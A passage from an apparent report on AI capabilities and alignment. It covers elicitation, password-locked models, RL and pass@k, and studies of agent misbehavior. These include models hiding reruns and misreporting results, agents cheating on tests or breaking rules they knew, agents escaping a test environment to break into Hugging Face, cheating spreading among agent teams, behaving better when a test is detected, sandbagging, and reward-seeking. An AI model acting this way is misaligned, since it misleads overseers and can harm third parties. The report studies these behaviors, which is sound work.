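| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Likely. Models have done this for several major results, but the test is 20 out of 20 papers. |

If AI can't write books and screenplays at the required level, it has to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. The bet may therefore depend on judgments of literary quality, or on whether a model can recognize the funny moments in a film.

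The list is also a strange test of whether AI has reached the human level. Hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, and nobody has done eight of the ten tasks. Chen and colleagues would put several of them in their superhuman tier, and a system could fail those and still have human-level intelligence. Most adults can follow an ordinary film, however, so failing to do that would be a real gap.

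### What the words mean

Some of the disagreement is over how to define AGI, which no test result can settle. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, judged that Astra met the definition of "competent AGI" that the firm had published 13 months earlier as the first of its four stages. Besides the definition in its charter, OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, speaking to Information Age, asked which humans this meant and what the AI had to be smarter at.

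The blog post *Turing cycles* criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people often use for superintelligence. Chen and colleagues distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but a reader who knows only their conclusion could easily think they are claiming much more. The post also argues that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

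The philosopher Edward Feser raises a deeper objection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), arguing that a definition based on tasks can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it. He takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another. In his view, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however convincing it looks, because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

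The comparison to a magician who only seems to saw an assistant in half fails in an important way, because a model that produces a valid proof has produced a real proof. Feser could reply that the model still doesn't understand the proof. That may be true, but a claim about understanding doesn't contradict the claim that models can do most cognitive tasks. A reader of his post asked whether there was anything that computers would never be able to do because they lack real intelligence. Unless the answer is yes, no test could check Feser's view.

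### Which abilities count

People can agree on a definition such as "almost all cognitive tasks" and still disagree about which tasks it covers. Chen and colleagues excuse gaps in a model's abilities because every person has gaps too. This is a good reply for abilities that many people lack, such as speaking Finnish, but a much weaker one for abilities that nearly all adults share, such as remembering last week without notes or counting the objects on a table.

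One such ability is setting goals. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the professors' reply to critics who say models lack agency. The professors compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked a question but could still be intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on the post, thinks this reply dismisses the objection too quickly. He finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting while pursuing them.

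Conner is right that the oracle doesn't answer this. The professors' own definition requires being able to do many of the cognitive tasks that people do, and an oracle could be very intelligent without that ability. A better reply is that models can now do some of this, such as working out the goal of an unfamiliar game. They still seldom decide for themselves what is worth doing, but their developers may have partly chosen this. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a contributor noted that companies want predictable products and that researchers have already built agents that set their own goals.

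Another objection is that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues answer that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralyzed, communicated mainly through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that requiring a body is a bias in favor of humans. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues had themselves defined general intelligence by what humans can do.

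The Hawking example shows that someone can lose the ability to move without losing intelligence. But Hawking could walk and use his hands until he was a young adult, so his case does not show that a system can acquire all of human intelligence without a body.

Learning is a third disputed ability. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would learn better from far less reading. No person meets that standard, so it is a standard for superintelligence. A more modest objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as a master who took one year.

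Learning speed matters more in most jobs than in chess. A chess master's skill is complete once acquired, but most jobs keep changing, and a slow learner falls behind. The important measure is therefore how fast a model learns after training, and the evidence on that is better for short games than for professional work.

Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and denies that it has reached the human level. He says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd reason, since matching a capable researcher at a range of tasks is evidence for the claim. He also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. That is harder to assess, though the new construction in another OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against the broader claim that AI lacks one.

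### What the evidence shows

Even people who agree on the definition and the list of abilities can disagree about what good performance shows. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test without being at all intelligent, so intelligence must involve more than giving the right answers.

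Maudlin is right about the concept, but nobody could build the table. If an interrogator types 100 words and has just ten sensible choices for each, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model is tiny by comparison, so it must work out most of its answers somehow. Maudlin replies that language models prove only that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table. But this assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

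His other argument is stronger. A shopper in a grocery store can tell at a glance that something is fruit, but one who knew that the store also sold wax apples would look more closely. Similarly, what we know about a system's origins should affect what we infer from its behavior. Chen and colleagues write that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for models. They are right, but the difference is justified because people's abilities correlate and a model's may not. We therefore need much more evidence before crediting a model with general intelligence.

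Other critics call models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems. One of these critics argued on Leiter Reports that models can interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them, so there was no reason to expect them to produce original proofs. AI systems produced several original proofs within months of that post.

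Another contributor to the discussion had already questioned the distinction. Questions and images have so many features that nearly every new example falls outside the training examples in some respect. If a new example has 1,000 independent features, each with a 99 percent chance of falling within the range seen in training, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A model that could only interpolate in this strict sense would fail almost all the time.

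Chen and colleagues are less convincing about invented facts. They say that inventing facts doesn't rule out general intelligence, because people also confidently state false memories. But a commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers might be wrong. Chen and colleagues' comparison shows that errors are compatible with intelligence, but models still seem worse than people at recognizing the limits of their knowledge, as GPT-6.2 Astra's high hallucination rate suggests.

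Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, since Astra was still well behind people at counting objects in pictures. But to refute a claim about *almost* all cognitive tasks, someone would have to show that such failures are common or serious enough to matter.

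Marcus mainly doubts how reliable the new abilities are outside the tests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the game worlds, as he had long said AI should. But he expected many problems in open-ended tasks, and better results where a program can check the answer. After OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the unreleased model behind them might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside checkable problems.

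The second possibility is too pessimistic for the models that outsiders can test, since GPT-5.2 Pro did well on GDPval's reports and spreadsheets, which no program could have checked. But METR's tests have supported Marcus' expectation that models do best on checkable problems.

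## Abilities that a model has but does not show

Many doubts about the breadth of AI rest on tasks that models fail. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not use it under the conditions of the test. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI had run into this problem with GPT-3, because predicting the next word is different from doing what a user asks. Given a question, GPT-3 might continue with more questions, as a quiz page would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they changed this in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

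1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model from step 1 to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

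The reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time.

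When GPT-3's prompt began with a few examples of the desired behavior, raters preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. By the formula above, that reduces the score difference from about 1.7 to about 0.9. The examples therefore closed roughly half the gap without changing any of GPT-3's connections.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argues that this training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of pre-training, too little to teach much that was new. Many people drew the broader lesson that alignment releases abilities a model already has. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which supports this view because more than 96 percent of the training prompts were in English and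 the training could hardly have taught it to do so.

The preference ratings are weaker evidence. Raters chose the more useful answer, and usefulness depends on format, tone and relevance as well as ability. A small model that attempts the task can easily beat a large one that goes off topic, but this reveals little about what either could do at its best. Despite its higher ratings, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests and on translation.

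Ratings also can't show whether training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. GPT-3 may already have been able to keep to the text, or the training may have taught InstructGPT to do it.

### Ways to bring out an ability

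*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well on a given test, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the knowledge the task requires. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since nobody can try every prompt.

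Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has. The common methods can all help, but most can also supply an ability the model lacks.

| Method | How it brings out an ability | When it supplies the ability instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Makes the task and the expected standard clear | The prompt explains the solution |
| Examples in the prompt | Show what a good answer looks like | The examples teach an unfamiliar rule |
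| Tools | Let the model calculate, search or enlarge a picture | The tool does the part that the test is about |
| More thinking time | Leaves room for intermediate steps | It doesn't, since nothing comes from outside |
| Brief fine-tuning (a little further training) | Makes the desired behavior the usual one | The training data teach the skill |

A single word can change how much of its ability a model shows. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, made a small model begin its answers to 120 AIME problems with "Alright", and its accuracy rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent. The word contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems. Wording can also hide ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Models may also underperform on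 purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### The fine-tuning test

If no prompt brings out a skill, evaluators can fine-tune the model on a few examples of the task. If its performance then improves sharply, the model probably had the skill already, because so few examples could not have taught it.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this reasoning on models whose hidden skills they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

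For programming and mathematics, which require long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which uses four-choice questions, took a few hundred examples. This may be because each MMLU answer is a single letter, which carries at most 2 bits of information, while a complete program gives much more information about the kind of answer the trainer wants. Training on examples from one subject could also recover hidden performance in another.

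The test can miss a skill. When the examples came from a mediocre model, performance stayed below the hidden level, no matter how many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognize correct answers instead of examples, recovered most of the programming skill. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model imitated a very weak model and so seldom produced a correct answer to reward. Skills that no one has hidden deliberately may be harder to recover. In a small-scale experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that acquired it later.

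The opposite error is to credit a model with already having a skill that the training taught it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose problems that a model had solved only after many attempts or had failed to solve in 256. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on 20 detailed solutions and then used reinforcement learning on a larger set of problems. The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. The few dozen solutions had apparently taught the models something that reinforcement learning could build on.

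One safeguard would be to give the same training to a similar model that has never encountered the skill. If that model improves just as quickly, the first model's improvement is not evidence of what it already knew. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) made a comparison of this kind for reinforcement learning in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning could extend a model's skills to a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if 1 percent of the pre-training problems used that setting, but not if 0.1 percent or fewer did.

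### Many attempts at the same problem

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers played a large part in turning language models into reasoning models. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new reasoning ability or makes existing ability more reliable. To find out, they compare a base model, which has only been pre-trained, with the same model after reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem.

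Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92. Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k attempts would include at least one of them:

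pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

A model's pass@256 can fall while its ordinary accuracy, pass@1, rises. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems in 5 percent of attempts. After training, it might solve six of them in 80 percent of attempts and never solve the other four. Its average pass@1 would rise from 5 to 48 percent, but its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100 percent to 60 percent.

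### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems it trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
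| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the model four times as reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, another model trained this way solved 19 at least once, while its base model solved 23, including all 19. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model can already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range.

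The usual training method helps explain the result. It samples a group of answers to each problem and adjusts the model according to how each answer's reward compares with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

If only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and training makes similar answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and, as Cai and colleagues point out, the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get a correct answer in fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight.

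Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. They had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025, though the base model still caught up on easier problems.

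Guessing probably explains only part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that their base model got right, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. The two groups also reached different conclusions about programming, where guessing rarely works, though they tested different models.

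The experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggests that both sides can be right. Their models learned to solve problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations during pre-training. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. When the researchers instead trained them on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were difficult but within reach, pass@128 on longer problems rose by as much as 42 percent. An answer counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't account for the gain.

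Other experiments mostly fit this account:

- **School mathematics.** *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, while longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.
- **Combining skills.** In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model that had practiced on two-part problems scored 69 percent on three-part ones, compared with 40 percent after practice on ordinary problems. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that such training failed unless the model had already seen some combined problems.
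- **New strategies.** In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where a problem required a kind of solution that the model had not practiced. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, disagree, reporting that much longer training produced strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling.

Agents may gain more from reinforcement learning, because they can use the result of one step to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which require finding the director's name first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. They call this a substantial expansion, but the trained model solved only five questions that the base model had not, and failed one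 that the base model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at where the improvement from training lies within an answer. They let the base model write but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. The small percentage does not show that the base model needed only slight help, because 4 percent of a typical answer is about 250 tokens, all chosen by the trained model. A chess player would also do much better if a grandmaster chose one move in 25, even if the player could not have found those moves alone.

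Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and training at the leading companies may differ in length and kind. The answer also depends on how many attempts a model is allowed. Even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, so "can solve" has to mean within some limit on attempts. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a million to one in two, it will almost certainly appear to have added a new ability in a test with 256 attempts, but in a test with 10 million it would appear to have made an existing ability more reliable.

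Pass@1 is the fairer measure for comparisons with people, who usually get one attempt at an exam question. Pass@k matters more when a program can check the answers, because the program can identify a valid proof even if the model produces only one in 256 attempts. Without such a check, a user would have to pick out the good answer, which may require the ability that the model was supposed to provide.

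## Whether alignment is the main remaining difficulty

A better prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has. Some people take a similar view of AI as a whole. They think capable systems already exist and the main remaining difficulty is alignment, which means getting those systems to pursue what people want.

### Three claims in one

The view combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

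- **Usefulness.** Models could already do most of the work people want to give them, if they reliably did what their users intended.
- **Breadth.** Models already have nearly all human cognitive abilities and lack only the right aims.
- **Safety.** The greatest danger from AI comes from what models may do with their abilities, even if some human abilities are still missing.

A model that is excellent at breaking into computers but bad at counting objects does not have human-level breadth. It could still be dangerous if it attacked unauthorized targets. Another model might always make an honest effort, and so be fairly safe, but lack the judgment to run a research project.

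### Inability and unintended aims

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it pursues something other than what people intended. One way to tell the difference is to forbid a shortcut, or change what the model believes will earn a reward, without helping it with the task. If its behavior changes, inability was not the whole explanation. Mistakes that nearly always make the model's results look better are also suspicious, because honest mistakes should sometimes make them look worse.

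| Failure | More likely cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra miscounts objects in a picture | Inability |
| A simulated robot fails to insert a key | Inability |
| A coding agent passes a faulty test with a forbidden trick | Unintended aim |
| An agent attacks a computer outside its permitted target | Unintended aim |
| GPT-6.2 Astra guesses when it doesn't know the answer | Could be either |
| A household robot switches off the stove while someone is cooking | Could be either |

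A model may guess because it can't detect that it lacks the answer, or because its training rewarded confident answers. Many failures in longer work similarly mix capability and alignment problems, and two tests of AI research show how hard these can be to separate.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, and gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. The models had to come up with ideas, test them and analyze the results without internet access.

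On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, but it also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If chance alone makes a method's score vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a useless method has an expected gain of zero from one run, about 1.2 points from the best of five, and about 1.5 points from the best of ten.

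The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also said little about the existing work behind their methods. Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. They leave open how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

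Perfect honesty would have improved the write-ups but not the methods. Sol's would still have achieved only 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, and Fable 5's would have achieved none. The dishonesty also meant that people had to check every result before they could use it.

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had trouble even with SDPO, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

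Fable 5's low score may have another cause. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit was in force during Epoch AI's test, the score is weaker evidence of what the underlying model could have done.

### Answering an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models can take on. The other was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional GPU time. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

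The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones. But the agents abandoned these ideas after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours but settled on a single method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, without designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

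In this case the agents were mostly honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time. The papers failed because the agents had poor research judgment, and better aims alone would not have fixed that.

The agents also broke explicit rules, such as the conference's nine-page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction, which can drop earlier instructions. Even a well-aligned agent could break a rule this way, so these violations are not necessarily alignment failures.

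Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems when it attempted one of the questions with OpenAI's own software. It also reported a negative finding honestly, although it had concealed its reruns in Epoch AI's test. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch AI asked for a higher number, which lucky reruns can produce, while a paper has to persuade a reviewer.

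### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

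| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences in ability don't seem to explain these cheating rates. In OpenAI's comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8 percent on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1 percent. Yet in Gray Swan's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as Astra's successor.

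Some of the cheating may still reflect poor understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The agent may have ignored the other team's interests, or it may not have worked out that the file was in use.

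An average can also obscure where the cheating happens. A rate of 4 percent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or every time in one scenario out of 25. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on a different benchmark, mostly in two environments. On that benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan reported the same rate for both models.

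Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and had every run audited. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The share that they solved legitimately was therefore

0.415 × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 0.261

or about 26 percent. METR (2026) had a similar difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured time horizon depended heavily on what METR detected in its runs and how it treated those cases.

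### Knowing the rules and breaking them

Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating without eliminating it, which suggests that models don't cheat only because they misunderstand the task. Kouremetis tested a prompt that listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more often with an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

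The Decoder reports that every leading model tested by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity evaluations. The institute counts an action as cheating if the rules prohibit it or it falls outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

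In the best-known case, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra was also better than Sol at turning known software flaws into working attacks, so a lack of skill probably does not explain its result.

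A result of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model that exceeds its scope in 3 percent of cases will still have no violations in 100 attempts about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI also both trained the model and designed the test. It reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's when the model is told to evade monitoring.

A model may also behave better because of signs that it is being tested. In one environment, peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice tried only the line that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. Still, it suggests that good behavior in an obvious test may not predict what a model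 does elsewhere.

### Cheating in teams

Agents' behavior also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and the only way to pass it was a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

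When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had gone through, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

A cheat in the record could suggest to an agent that cheating is allowed or teach it how to cheat. Vaid found evidence of both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, although the agents could see the same code. But when Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Some agents had apparently stayed honest at first because they didn't know a trick that worked. A low cheating rate can therefore partly reflect a lack of ability, and it may rise as models become more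 skilled.

That doesn't explain the behavior of Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It had detected the fault and still followed the rule. But the same model cheated in about 30 percent of runs on peralice's benchmark, so its good behavior did not extend to every kind of task.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, and in one experiment a warning cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84.

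Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the task heavily affects how far cheating spreads.

### Seeking reward

A model that wants to help its user and a model that wants a high score will act the same way whenever helping the user earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. Their method has three steps:

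1. Write many synthetic documents saying that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents that say the opposite.
3. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest, and compare how often they break it.

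Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning because describing the grader's wishes in the prompt may lead a model to treat the situation as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
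| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two late copies had nearly the same abilities and differed mainly in what they believed about the grader and OpenAI's leadership, so the experiment is unusually clear evidence about aims. It also shows that a model can become more capable and less aligned with its developers' wishes in the same training run. But o3 dates from 2025, and the versions in the experiment lacked the safety training that developers normally add.

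Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to cheat, or "reward-hack", strengthened the effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted the trained version's behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for explaining why such traits spread during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favor strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one of these, because nearly every training environment has a grader. The variety that broadens models' abilities could therefore also make them more likely to seek reward.

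### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) studied this on older Claude models at Anthropic. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) also helped.

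Training directly on cases like those in the test was less successful, because it raised scores on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. A model can apparently learn to pass an alignment test without becoming better behaved in general.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026), of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He says alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found some methods that generalize, because improvement on one test and a set of audits is far from reliable behavior everywhere.

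Bad behavior can also generalize. InternetUA cites research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### Does alignment limit usefulness?

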